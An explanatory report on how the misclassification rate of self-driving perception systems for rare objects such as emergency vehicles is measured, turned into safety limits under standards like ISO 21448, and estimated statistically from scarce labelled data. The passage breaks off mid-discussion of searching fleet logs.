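# Validating and re-licensing driving vision systems by their error rate on rare objects

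## What counts as a misclassification, and how is its rate stated?

An automated driving system is a set of sensors, computers and software that does all the driving of a vehicle within stated limits. The best-known examples are the robotaxis of Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet. Driver assistance may steer, brake and hold a lane, but a person remains the driver and must supervise it throughout. If driver assistance fails to recognise a fire truck, the driver still can, whereas a robotaxi has nobody behind the wheel to notice the error.

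The stated limits make up the system's operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which an authority or the maker has approved it. Engineers usually call this the "operational design domain", the term in SAE J3016, the industry standard that also sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) quotes the standard's definition, which covers the environment, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular road features. An error rate applies to the domain in which it was measured, so a rate from dry streets in Phoenix is weak evidence of how the system will perform on a mountain road in snow.

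*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) summarises the basic design shared by most automated vehicles as perceive, plan, act. The perception system turns raw images and laser and radar returns into a description of the surroundings, typically a list of objects, each with a position, size, speed and class. Planning software computes a manoeuvre from that description, and the brakes and steering carry it out. The planner has no other information about the road, so if a fire truck is missing from the list, it computes a path through the space where the truck stands.

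### One fire truck, from camera frame to manoeuvre

Suppose a fire truck stands in the right-hand lane 150 metres ahead with its lights flashing. Several sensors detect it at once. Waymo (2021) reports that its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, has a range of up to 300 metres. It also says that lidar supplies depth and shape, cameras supply colour and other visual features, and radar measures speed even in rain or fog. Detection software draws a three-dimensional box around the object and assigns it a class. A tracker then links the boxes from successive frames, so the planner receives one truck with a history rather than a new truck several times a second.

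A box with the class "vehicle" does not record whether the vehicle has flashing lights. *Detection of Active Emergency Vehicles using Per-Frame CNNs and Output Smoothing* (Fan, Bidstrup and colleagues, 2022) describes how the self-driving company Aurora added that information. The software projects the corners of each tracked box into the camera image, cuts out the square that contains them and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. It skips any vehicle less than 18 pixels wide, which in practice sets a maximum range. A deep network then estimates the probability that each cut-out shows an emergency vehicle with its beacons lit.

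Because the beacons flash, every bulb was dark in 8.2% of the frames of active emergency vehicles. A short piece of conventional code called the smoother therefore stores the last 25 outputs for each track. It marks the truck as an active emergency vehicle once there are at least six frames and more than half of the stored outputs are positive.

The planner can apply the rules for emergency vehicles only after the car has recognized one. In VentureBeat's *How Waymo is training self-driving vehicles to detect emergency vehicles*, Waymo says its cars pull over for a siren behind them and yield at an intersection for a siren ahead. Cars detect sirens with microphones, which *Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving* (2021), written at a Baidu company, recommends because buildings, trees and other traffic often block the cameras.

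Most of the difficulty starts with the deep network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers that are set by fitting them to labelled examples. Nobody writes a rule about ladders or red paint. Fan and colleagues took a standard image network, ResNet-18, already trained on a large collection of general photographs, and trained it further on their own cut-outs. Early versions gave false positives for brake lights in a queue, the flashing lights of construction vehicles and reflections of the sun, and these mistakes showed what the network had learned. Abrecht and colleagues point out that people mostly can't interpret or formally analyse the features such a network extracts, so evaluating it is largely limited to statistical tests of a black box. An engineer can inspect the smoother line by line but has little to judge the network by except how often it errs.

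### The kinds of error

A missed detection is a failure to report an object that is present. A misclassification is a report of an object in the right place but with the wrong class. A false alarm is a report of an object that does not exist, or of an emergency vehicle where there is only a gritter with an amber light. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) adds state errors, such as a wrong speed or position for an object that the system otherwise reports correctly.

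Failing to detect a fire truck can end in a collision with it. A false alarm can make the car brake hard for nothing and be hit from behind. The harm from a misclassification is harder to judge. If the system labels a fire truck "truck", the car will still brake for it as a large solid object in the lane, but it loses the behavior specific to fire trucks: yielding to the siren, keeping clear of the scene, and staying off the hoses.

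Researchers disagree about how much a label matters. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, hold that a wrong label is better than no detection, and they devised a score that gives partial credit for near misses such as a child labelled as an adult. *AdaptiveShape* (2023) goes further, arguing that real traffic rarely requires a vehicle's exact class. That is reasonable for a bus and a lorry, but not for emergency vehicles, which can call for different behaviour from other vehicles of the same size and speed. A better test is whether the error causes harm. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, a network does no harm when it mistakes an unfamiliar stop-type sign for another sign that also requires a stop. By that standard, labelling an ambulance as a police car is harmless, but labelling a fire truck as a delivery truck is not. Hoss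 and colleagues describe a formal version, "incurred severity", which compares the worst harm that could follow from the action computed on the wrong label with the worst harm under the right one.

Errors of this sort are common in research systems. Ma and colleagues found that their detectors most often mistook emergency vehicles for cars, the most common vehicle class. Their best method reached an average precision of 28.0 for emergency vehicles, far below its 68.1 for trucks and 88.5 for cars. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and combines missed objects and false reports over a range of confidence settings, so a score of 28 does not mean the method missed 72% of emergency vehicles. Results from research detectors on a public dataset also do not give the error rate of any car on the road.

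Whether a detection counts as a hit or a miss depends on a convention. Scoring software pairs each reported object with a real one, and some benchmarks reject a pair if the two centres are more than two metres apart. *AdaptiveShape* notes that sensor data often give no information about the length of a large vehicle, because part of it is hidden. A detector that sees a fire truck from directly behind may therefore locate its rear exactly but misplace its centre by three metres. These benchmarks would then count one missed detection and one false alarm, even though the detection would have stopped the car in time.

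### Ground truth and the list of classes

Ground truth is the label, usually supplied by people, that testers treat as correct when they score the system's output. At Aurora, labellers watched a short video of each vehicle and classified it as a police car, ambulance, fire truck or none of these. They then marked, in each frame of an emergency vehicle, whether its beacons were flashing and whether a bulb was lit at that instant. The network had to predict whether a bulb was lit, so "no" counts as correct for a frame in which all the bulbs are dark, even if the vehicle is responding to an emergency with its beacons flashing.

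Abrecht and colleagues warn that labelling mistakes can push a measured error rate up or down. The risk grows as the true rate falls. Suppose a system misclassifies one ambulance in 1,000 and the labellers mislabel five of the same 1,000. Most of the disagreements between the system and the labels will then be labelling errors.

The list of permitted classes matters as much. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), which presents a dataset of unusual driving scenes, groups police cars, ambulances and fire trucks under "emergency vehicle" and lists "truck" separately. Under that list, confusing a fire truck with a truck is an error, but confusing it with an ambulance is not. Ma and colleagues note that two widely used public datasets, KITTI and Waymo's, label only three common classes, so nobody can use them to compute an error rate for fire trucks.

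A rare class is a kind of object that makes up a very small share of the objects a system encounters. Ma and colleagues count a class as rare if it has fewer than 5,000 labelled instances in a dataset. In nuScenes, the public dataset they mainly used, the most common class has 1,670 times as many labels as the rarest. Aurora's collection held about 12,000 vehicles, of which 3.4% were emergency vehicles, and 13.4% of those were fire vehicles. If both percentages refer to vehicles rather than frames, the collection held roughly 55 fire vehicles. A quarter of the collection was set aside for testing.

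### Per frame, per encounter, per mile, per hour

The same system has several error rates, which can differ by orders of magnitude. The rate per frame is the easiest to measure, because networks process frames, but it is also the easiest to misread. Suppose a network misclassifies one frame in ten, and a smoother like Aurora's takes the majority result from 25 frames. If the failures fall at random, the majority is wrong in about one set of 25 frames in six million. If they all fall on one truck in ten, perhaps those in an unfamiliar livery, the car fails to recognise those trucks even with the smoother, although the rate per frame is still 10%.

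Real failures cluster in time. *PaniCar* (2025) reports tests on cars with flashing emergency lights, filmed in the dark at 24 frames a second. A widely used detector's confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, whatever the colour of the car. Each cycle lasts about 18 frames, so low-confidence frames come in runs, and the 720 frames in a 30-second clip are far from being 720 independent trials.

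Oboril and colleagues ran a lidar detector over 25,200 frames, or 1.4 hours, and found three serious missed detections lasting 17 frames in all. Counted by frame, the error rate is 0.07%, or 12.1 missed frames per hour (the paper mistakenly prints "per second"). Counted by event, it is 2.1 missed detections per hour. From the frame count, they derived a mean time between collisions of 1,523 seconds, about 25 minutes. Using the three events in the same model instead gives 2.4 hours. They acknowledge a weakness in their method, which gives one miss of 500 frames the same score as 100 misses of five frames each. Three events also give only a rough estimate of the rate, so engineers also quote an upper confidence bound, a value calculated to equal or exceed the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%.

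For most purposes the better unit is the encounter, which is one meeting between the car and one object or scene, however many frames it lasts. Counting encounters requires a deadline, because correctly labelling a fire truck only when it is ten metres away is too late to be useful. The count also depends on settings outside the network. Using the same network throughout, Fan and colleagues found that requiring 50% of the stored outputs to be positive lowered the share of active emergency vehicles detected by about half a percent, compared with no such requirement, while requiring 70% lowered it by 20%.

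To get from encounters to miles one needs the exposure, meaning how often encounters of a given kind occur per mile or per hour. Waymo (2023) put its own at roughly one active emergency vehicle per 100 miles, or hundreds a day across the fleet. Fire trucks and ambulances are thus rare as a share of objects and quite ordinary as events. The conversion is a multiplication:

failures per mile = encounters per mile × failures per encounter

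A hypothetical system meets one emergency vehicle per 100 miles and fails to recognise one in 1,000 of them, either by not detecting it or by misclassifying it.

| Unit | Failure rate | What the conversion needs |
|---|---|---|
| Per encounter | 1 in 1,000 | nothing further |
| Per mile | 1 in 100,000 | one encounter per 100 miles |
| Per hour | 1 in 5,000 | an average speed of 20 mph |
| Per week, whole fleet | 10 | a million miles driven a week |

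If a fleet encounters 10,000 emergency vehicles a week and classifies 99.9% of them correctly, it still fails ten times a week. The failure rate per encounter measures the perception system's skill. The rate per mile or per week measures how often the public is exposed to a failure, which also depends on how common emergency vehicles are. If the same cars moved from a district where they encounter one every 100 miles to a district where they encounter one every 400, their failure rate per mile would fall to a quarter with no change to the perception system. A developer who quotes only one of these rates leaves out how often the cars encounter emergency vehicles.

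Real fleets have reached this scale. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company on more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026. At the exposure Waymo gave in 2023, that would mean about 2.2 million encounters with active emergency vehicles, and the assumed failure rate would turn 2,200 of them into failures. (Waymo has published no such rate, and its exposure has surely shifted as it entered new cities.)

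A recognition failure does not always cause a crash, since a missed truck may be in another lane or the car may be stopping anyway. Hoss and colleagues therefore reserve the word "safe" for the whole vehicle and call a perception system at best "reliable". The failure rate still affects the risk of a crash. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models a car that drives perfectly once it has detected a hazard. In that model, the probability of an accident was visibly higher with a perception failure rate of 1 in 1,000 than with 1 in 10,000.

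### What a licence means for a machine

An authority licenses a particular automated driving system for a particular operating domain, whereas a person's driving licence covers a type of vehicle on almost any road, in any weather. In California, for example, the Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger operating domain for Waymo on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's letter to the state's Public Utilities Commission. The approval added parts of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento, and allowed a new vehicle, the Ojai.

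Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had confirmed that Waymo's programme for working with police and fire crews was consistent with industry standards. This was a private review rather than a licence, so it did not decide whether Waymo's vehicles were allowed to drive. Some authorities do not issue approvals in advance. Hoss and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the American federal regulator followed a "nonregulatory approach" and left manufacturers to document their own safety work.

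Re-licensing is the renewed approval of a driver or a driving system after a change, a lapse or a failure. People change slowly between renewals, but Waymo wrote in 2023 that its software updates "come out like clockwork" and reach the entire fleet. Each update may alter the network whose errors have just been counted. Oboril and colleagues pointed out that approval could not keep pace with the updates if every licensing request required exhaustive road testing.

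## How low does the error rate have to be?

Authorities set safety targets for whole cars, in crashes or injuries, but perception tests count missed and mislabelled objects. Engineers need a model that links perception errors to crashes to judge whether an error rate is low enough. Oboril and colleagues, who worked at Intel and the driving-technology company Mobileye, built one that lets a developer recalculate the crash rate from newly measured perception errors after each software update.

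### From a crash rate to a limit on misses

Because a perception error causes a collision only in some traffic situations, the model multiplies two quantities:

crashes per hour = perception errors per hour × share of time in situations where such an error causes a crash

The model does this separately for errors that understate the danger, such as a missed vehicle, and errors that overstate it, such as a false alarm. A miss is dangerous when a slow vehicle is ahead, and a false alarm is dangerous when somebody is following too closely. It then adds up the products over several speed ranges, weighting each range by its share of driving time. Dividing one by the total gives the mean time between failures, here the average number of hours between collisions.

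The required error rate depends heavily on which errors count. An error is "safety-relevant" only if it changes whether the car makes an emergency manoeuvre, and "severe" only if the resulting collision could cause severe or fatal injuries. In the motorway example, a collision meets that test if the two vehicles' speeds differ by more than 30 km/h. The model leaves out planning errors, on the assumption that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules, can keep the car safe as long as its perception is correct. The entire crash allowance therefore goes to perception errors. If planning or braking faults also cause crashes, the share left for perception is smaller.

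### The German motorway example

Oboril and colleagues applied the model to cars following one another on German motorways at 80 to 180 km/h. They left out false alarms, because a phantom object would have noticeable consequences in this traffic only if it caused hard braking for more than a second. To find how often a car is in a position where a miss would matter, they used highD, a collection of 150 hours of motorway traffic filmed by drones. They counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the car behind was faster and less than five seconds from hitting it.

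| Speed range | Share of driving time | Part of that time in a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| All speeds | 100% | | 19.9% |

A severe miss would thus lead to a crash about a fifth of the time. (The paper prints the weighting factor as 0.176, which is the value for the middle speed range alone. Its table gives 0.199, and its results agree with that.)

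The human baseline comes from accident statistics. Oboril and colleagues cite 19,980 severe accidents over 252.8 billion kilometres on German motorways in 2019. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one severe accident in about 130,000 hours of driving, which they round down to 100,000 hours when they set the limit. Dividing one crash per 100,000 hours by 0.199 gives a limit of 5 severe misses per 100,000 hours, or one in 20,000 hours. At 100 km/h, that is one severe miss in two million kilometres. Without the rounding, the limit is 3.9 per 100,000 hours.

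The baseline's 19,980 "severe" accidents are probably all the motorway injury accidents of the year, which is a bigger problem than rounding. Destatis' *Verkehrsunfälle* (2020), the monthly report of Germany's Federal Statistical Office for December 2019, lists 1,558 motorway accidents in which anybody was hurt, however slightly. Twelve such months would make about 18,700. December's accidents killed 25 people and put 387 in hospital for at least a day, so at most 412 of the 1,558 were severe. If December was typical, human drivers go at least 480,000 hours between severe accidents, and the limit for matching them falls from 5 severe misses per 100,000 hours to about 1.

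Research detectors are far from meeting either figure. The lidar detector that Oboril and colleagues tested missed 12.1 frames per hour, roughly 240,000 times the limit of 5 per 100,000 hours, or more than 40,000 times the limit if one counts separate misses instead of frames. They chose an academic detector that finds about 90% of objects only to show how the model works, and they expected a real car with several kinds of sensor to do much better. The detector's errors also came from a different dataset, Lyft's, because no public collection of motorway sensor data was large enough. Because they had no speed data, they assumed that every missed vehicle was stationary.

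### When errors and danger coincide

Multiplying the two rates is correct only if a miss is no more likely in a dangerous situation than in a safe one. Some of the same researchers concede in a related paper, *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), that the hazards a system overlooks may be a different and harder kind from those it detects. A fire truck parked across a lane at night fits that description. Its beacons can interfere with the detector, its shape is rare in the training data, and it blocks the car's path.

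In the motorway example, the crash rate can be at most five times what the target allows. Suppose a system makes 5 severe misses per 100,000 hours, averaged over all its driving. If they all happen during the dangerous fifth of the time, all five end in crashes instead of one. This limit holds only if the average was measured over a representative mix of traffic, not just on quiet roads.

The traffic data are uncertain too. They describe human drivers, and an automated car that keeps different gaps will meet dangerous situations at a different rate. Oboril and colleagues also found that the speed distribution in highD still changed considerably with each added recording, so even 150 hours did not adequately represent German motorway driving.

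### Frames, hazards and obstacles

The other doubtful assumption is that every frame is a new situation, and it can greatly change the estimated failure rate. In *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023) calculated 0.11 failures per hour for a published pedestrian detector that was right in 99.16% of 8,000 frames, or 267 seconds of video. Their formula treats the remaining 0.84% as the chance of failing at all during the 267 seconds. If each wrong frame counts as a failure, the same data give about 900 per hour.

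Popov and colleagues count hazards that last several seconds. In their model, a car moves between normal driving and hazards, and it recognises each hazard at once, recognises it late or overlooks it until it has passed. In highD traffic at 100 to 130 km/h, a hazard lasted about 4 seconds and the next began about 18 seconds after it ended, which makes roughly 160 hazards an hour. When the system initially overlooked 5 hazards in 10,000, the modelled probability of an accident within 9,100 hours was almost 8%. That is about one accident per 110,000 hours, close to the human baseline that both papers use.

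The two models therefore set very different limits. Popov and colleagues allow five overlooked hazards in 10,000, or about one every 12 hours, while Oboril and colleagues allow one severe miss in 20,000 hours. Part of the gap arises because a severe miss is defined as one that can cause a serious collision. The rest comes from the assumed chance that a miss leads to a crash. Oboril and colleagues assume that a severe miss in a dangerous situation always does. Popov and colleagues put the chance of an accident after an overlooked hazard at around 1 in 10,000, and varied the figure because they had no suitable data. The permitted error rate depends heavily on this probability, which neither team measured.

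Popov and colleagues also report that raising the average time a hazard went unnoticed from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds made no visible difference. This is because their model sets the chance of an accident separately from the length of the delay. On a real motorway, a car at 120 km/h travels 80 metres in the extra 2.4 seconds.

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler method that works however closely failures in different frames are linked. Its model is a car that drives along a straight road at constant speed and has to brake for stationary obstacles. The car hits an obstacle only if it misses the obstacle in every frame of the approach, and the chance of that cannot exceed the chance of failure in the most reliable frame. If each of ten frames fails 10% of the time, the failure rate per obstacle is at most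 10%.

The limit for the perception system is the target collision rate divided by the rate at which the car meets obstacles. If the target is less than one collision per 100,000 km and the road has less than one obstacle per 100 km, the car may miss at most one obstacle in 1,000. Vaicenavicius and colleagues don't claim that their example is realistic, but it gives the limit per encounter, which is more useful for fire trucks than a limit per kilometre. Because the developer counts the obstacles separately, that count may still be usable after an update to the network.

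### A fire truck taken for an ordinary truck

None of these calculations would count it as an error to label a fire truck as an ordinary truck, so a car could have a crash rate a hundred times below the target and still never pull over for an ambulance. Oboril and colleagues compare the true distance to the vehicle ahead, the distance the system reports, and the minimum safe distance. They treat an error as relevant if the reported distance is safe and the true one is not. They ignore the vehicle's class, so a fire truck reported as a truck at the correct distance is a perfect detection. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) considers the kind of road user, but only to grade how bad a collision with an undetected one would be.

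The human baseline has the same gap, because Destatis counts only accidents to which somebody called the police. A driver who delays an ambulance for a minute without hitting it does not appear in its accident tables. A target for yielding therefore needs its own baseline, the share of encounters in which human drivers fail to give way in time. Researchers could measure this with cameras on ambulances, but they would first have to agree on what "in time" means and which encounters require a car to yield.

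A target based on harm is also possible. ISO 21448, an international standard on the safety of driving functions, contains a worked example that would fit. As Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, set it out, the calculation is:

tolerable rate of harm = rate of the hazardous behaviour × probability that it creates a dangerous situation × probability that nobody averts the harm × probability that the harm is severe

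The developer solves this for the rate of the behaviour. Putze and colleagues stress that hazardous behaviour includes omissions, so failing to yield qualifies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an authority tolerates one severely harmful ambulance delay per 100 million miles. Suppose also that one in 10 failures to yield blocks the ambulance, that other drivers cannot clear a way past in half of those cases, and that one in 50 of the resulting delays makes a patient severely worse. Then one in 1,000 failures to yield causes severe harm, so the car can fail to yield at most once per 100,000 miles. If it has to yield once every 1,000 miles, it can fail in at most one in 100 encounters. If one in 5 delays were that harmful, instead of one in 50, the limit would be one in 1,000 encounters.

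Real values would have to come from dispatch records, hospitals and fleet logs. Driving over a hose or into a fire scene would need separate calculations. The standard also limits what counts as harm, because it uses the definition from an older standard, which covers injury to people and excludes damage to property. A house that burns down because a robotaxi delayed the fire engine would not count as harm unless somebody was hurt.

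### What the standards require

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electronics, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, released in June 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), where a system works as built but is not good enough for the situation. A network's mislabeling of a fire truck falls under ISO 21448 because no part has failed.

Under that standard, a developer identifies hazards and sets an acceptance criterion for each, the level above which its risk is unreasonable. The developer then chooses validation targets, measurable values that serve as evidence that the system meets the criterion. The risk that remains after all improvements is the residual risk. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the developer must also set up field monitoring to check that the system stays within its criteria. *The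 Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers break the overall criteria down into targets for each class of scenario. One class could be an ambulance approaching from behind.

Two provisions matter for rare objects. The first requires the residual risk to be below the acceptance criteria and also requires that no known scenario could put specific road users at unreasonable risk. A developer that knows its cars fail to recognise a certain fire truck therefore cannot offset this with a good average elsewhere. Under the second, the initial evaluation of a hazard covers only whether it could cause harm and whether people could generally control it, not how often the situation arises. Putze and colleagues regard this as a step back from the finer grading in ISO 26262, which is a fair general criticism. For fire trucks and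 ambulances, however, the coarser evaluation has an advantage, because nobody can dismiss the hazard at the outset because it is rare.

ISO 21448 does not set a permitted error rate. Putze and colleagues found that none of its clauses on evaluating hazards, analysing their causes or planning tests requires anyone to quantify the risk. It mentions some principles for choosing a number, including being at least as good as what already exists and keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable. Civil aviation is stricter, with a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The lack of a fixed rate matters legally because a German ordinance on automated vehicles accepts compliance with ISO 21448 as proof that a safety assessment is up to date.

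Putze and colleagues also fault the standard's worked example. It allows for only one hazardous behaviour behind each harm, though there may be several. It also assumes that the other probabilities are known from field data and do not depend on the car, though a car's route planning affects what it meets. They would add up every known chain of events that leads to the harm, and have the developer justify each probability for the system in question. Their point also limits the saving that Vaicenavicius and colleagues hoped for, because the old count of obstacles may no longer apply if an update changes the routes.

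ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a newer document that covers the learned parts of a system. It addresses the risk that "output insufficiencies" of an AI component, such as mislabelling a fire truck, make the vehicle behave unsafely. ISO says the document describes properties of AI systems that a developer can use to argue for the "absence of unreasonable risk". A draft from August 2024 had sections on designing metrics and thresholds and on deriving safety requirements, where a limit on misclassification would belong. ISO has listed the document for revision since February 2026.

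### As good as a human, or ten times better

People disagree about how low the error rate should be. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving wrote in 2017 that licensing was "not justifiable" without "at least a diminution in harm" compared with human driving. Popov and colleagues cite the same report for a slightly weaker rule, that the car be at least as safe as a human driver. Oboril and colleagues call 10 to 100 times better "a good target". On their motorway figures, that would reduce the permitted severe misses from 5 per 100,000 hours to between 5 per million and 5 per ten million.

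One argument for a less strict standard is that a car that crashes even slightly less than people do prevents injuries. Another is that making the standard ten times stricter requires roughly ten times as much evidence. Richter and colleagues argue for a stricter standard on the grounds that drivers overestimate their own ability, so they will not accept a machine that drives only as well as the average person. This argument is about public opinion and doesn't establish how many times safer the machine must be.

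The uncertainty in the model is a better reason to set a stricter limit. If human drivers go 480,000 hours between severe accidents, and if every miss coincides with danger, a car can make only about 2 severe misses per million hours to match them. Oboril and colleagues derive a limit of 5 per million for a car ten times better than a human. On those pessimistic assumptions, a car at that limit would have severe accidents more than twice as often as a human driver.

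## How is the error rate on a rare class estimated from labelled data?

To show that a system meets a limit such as one failure in 1,000 encounters, testers need encounters that somebody has labelled. The simplest evidence is a long run of them without a failure. If the true failure rate is p and the encounters are independent, the system gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers rule out every value of p that would give so clean a record less than a 5% chance. The boundary lies where

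(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p when p is small

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. This is the zero-failure bound, also known as the rule of three. After 300 clean encounters, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1%. Getting it down to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean encounters, or about 47,000 if the system fails once.

| Failure rate to rule out | Encounters needed with no failure | With one failure | With two failures |
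|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

Testers have to choose a test plan before they start. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) warn in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* that extending a test in response to the errors seen so far biases the result.

The plans in the zero-failure column need the fewest encounters, but good systems often fail them. A system that fails once in 20,000 encounters has half the failure rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 10,000, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a failure. A system that fails once in 100,000 passes 74% of the time. With 47,000 encounters and one failure allowed, that second system passes 92% of the time.

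A system that passes the test can have less than a 95% chance of meeting the limit. In an example from Berk and colleagues, only 20% of the systems tested are good enough, and half of those pass. Out of 100 systems, 10 good ones pass, and so do 4 of the 80 bad ones, by luck. So 4 of the 14 approved systems, nearly 30%, miss the limit.

Some prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a "prior", a spread of plausible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. This gives the probability that the system meets the target. With Jeffreys' prior, a standard way to express ignorance, a test with no failures needs 1.92/p trials, where p is the maximum allowed failure rate. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, that is 19,200 trials. Another common prior requires 3/p, the same as the non-Bayesian calculation. The reduction of about a third comes entirely from the choice of prior, so an authority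 has good reason to set the prior itself.

### What the public datasets contain

Public datasets fall far short of these numbers. nuScenes has 1,166,187 labelled boxes, of which 493,322 are cars, 638 are police vehicles and 49 are ambulances, according to the official counts reproduced in the data card *NuScenes Dataset*. Its list of 23 classes has no entry for fire trucks.

These boxes come from even fewer vehicles. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes the dataset as 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, with two labelled frames per second. One vehicle can have about 40 boxes in a scene, so the 49 ambulance boxes could come from as few as two ambulances. A perfect score on two independent ambulances is compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%.

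The official detection task excludes these vehicles. *nuScenes* (2019) merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which left ten classes and put ambulances and police vehicles under "void". The 2026 paper still describes the benchmark as having ten classes, so a detector can rank first without being scored on ambulances. *SalienDet* (2023), which presents a method for detecting unfamiliar objects, merged emergency vehicles into "car" before training and testing, so mistaking an emergency vehicle for an ordinary car could not count as an error.

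A newer dataset, *EMT* (2025), has a class for ambulances, police cars and fire engines with red and blue lights, and excludes road-maintenance vehicles with yellow lights. It also lists the number of individual vehicles as well as the number of bounding boxes. The vehicle count is more useful for estimating a failure rate, and more datasets should include it.

Even a large number of examples would not be a random sample of driving. *nuScenes Revisited* (2025) describes the dataset's 1,000 scenes, which total 5.6 hours, as "carefully selected", and according to the data card, the routes were meant to capture rare classes. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch note that traffic is so varied that independent, representative samples are very difficult to draw, and that rare variants of a class may be missing even when the class is present. For example, a dataset can contain many fire trucks but no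 airport fire truck.

Company collections are better, but can still give only a loose bound on the failure rate. If Aurora's collection held about 55 fire vehicles and a quarter of them went into the test set, a perfect score on those 14 would only show that the failure rate is below 19%.

### Why 638 boxes can be worth 22

The zero-failure bound requires independent trials, and successive frames of one police car are nearly the same picture. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

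n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of boxes, m is the number of boxes per vehicle, and ρ is the correlation between results for two boxes of the same vehicle. If ρ is 0, each box counts as an independent observation. If ρ is 1, all the boxes of a vehicle together count as one observation, however long the vehicle was in view.

nuScenes has 638 police boxes. If we assume that they come from 20 cars, with 32 boxes each on average and a correlation of 0.9, the divisor is 28.8 and the boxes count as about 22 independent observations. If the system made no errors on them, a tester who treated every box as independent would claim a failure rate below 0.5%, but the corrected bound is about 13%. The formula also assumes that every car contributes equally many boxes. If a few cars supply most of them, the number of independent observations is lower than 22.

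Berk and colleagues deal with the same problem by counting runs of errors instead of single ones. A lidar or radar scans the road in cycles, and an error in one cycle makes an error in the next more likely, because the gust of rain or the low sun that caused it is still there. A single bad cycle rarely matters, since driving functions usually wait for several consistent cycles before they react. The quantity to estimate is therefore the rate of at least j errors in a row:

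rate of j in a row = rate of (j − 1) in a row × probability that the run continues

Suppose one cycle in 1,000 starts a run of errors. If errors were independent, about one run in a million would reach three cycles, but if each error has a 90% chance of being followed by another, 81% would. When long runs are rare, they are roughly independent of each other, so the zero-failure bound applies to them.

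Encounters can also be correlated. A robotaxi that passes the same fire station every day encounters the same three trucks, in the same livery and often in the same light. A thousand such encounters provide little evidence about the error rate on trucks in another city, so a careful tester groups encounters by vehicle or fire department before applying the formula.

### Why average precision is not a failure rate

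Papers on rare classes mostly report average precision, and no formula turns it into a failure rate. A detector attaches a confidence score to every box, and the user sets a threshold below which the software discards the box. At any given threshold,

precision = correct reports / all reports

recall = correct reports / all real objects

A lower confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds. The nuScenes scoring software computes it once for each of four matching distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres between the centres of the detection and the labelled object) and takes the mean. The detector in a car on the road runs at one threshold, and its miss rate is 1 minus the recall at that threshold.

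Two detectors can have the same average precision and very different miss rates. Suppose one detector finds 60% of ambulances with no false alarms and misses the other 40% at every threshold. Another finds every ambulance, but 40% of its detections are false alarms at every threshold. Both have an average precision of 60. Average precision also depends on the other traffic in the test. Including ten times as many white vans produces more false alarms and lowers average precision, even though the detector misses the same ambulances.

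*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) reports its main results for three groups of classes, sorted by number of labels, and gives the figures for single classes in an appendix. A good average for the rarest group can hide a bad result for emergency vehicles. The paper's partial-credit score also ignores a detection that overlaps an object of a related class, which the ordinary score would count as a false alarm. This is sensible for ranking research detectors, but it leaves out part of the confusion between classes that a licensing authority wants to measure.

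The maximum distance at which objects are scored also matters. The nuScenes protocol scores vehicles only within 50 metres. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), from the American standards institute NIST, uses a stopping formula under which a car travelling at 30 mph on wet asphalt needs 50.7 metres to stop comfortably, with a reaction time of one second. A detector could therefore have a perfect score and still recognise a stationary fire truck too late for the car to stop comfortably.

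UL 4600 is a voluntary American safety standard for autonomous products. According to Hoss and colleagues, the version put to a vote requires manufacturers to support their claims about perception with at least the rates of missed objects and false reports, while other metrics are optional.

### Getting more from few labels

Fleets record far more emergency vehicles than the public datasets contain, and the main cost is finding and labelling them. Engineers can search the logs with a second network, with siren recordings or with the dispatch records of the fire service. What they find depends on how they search. If the search finds a share s_f of the encounters in which the system failed and a share s_c of those it handled correctly, then

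measured failure rate = p × s_f / (p × s_f + (1 − p) × s_c)

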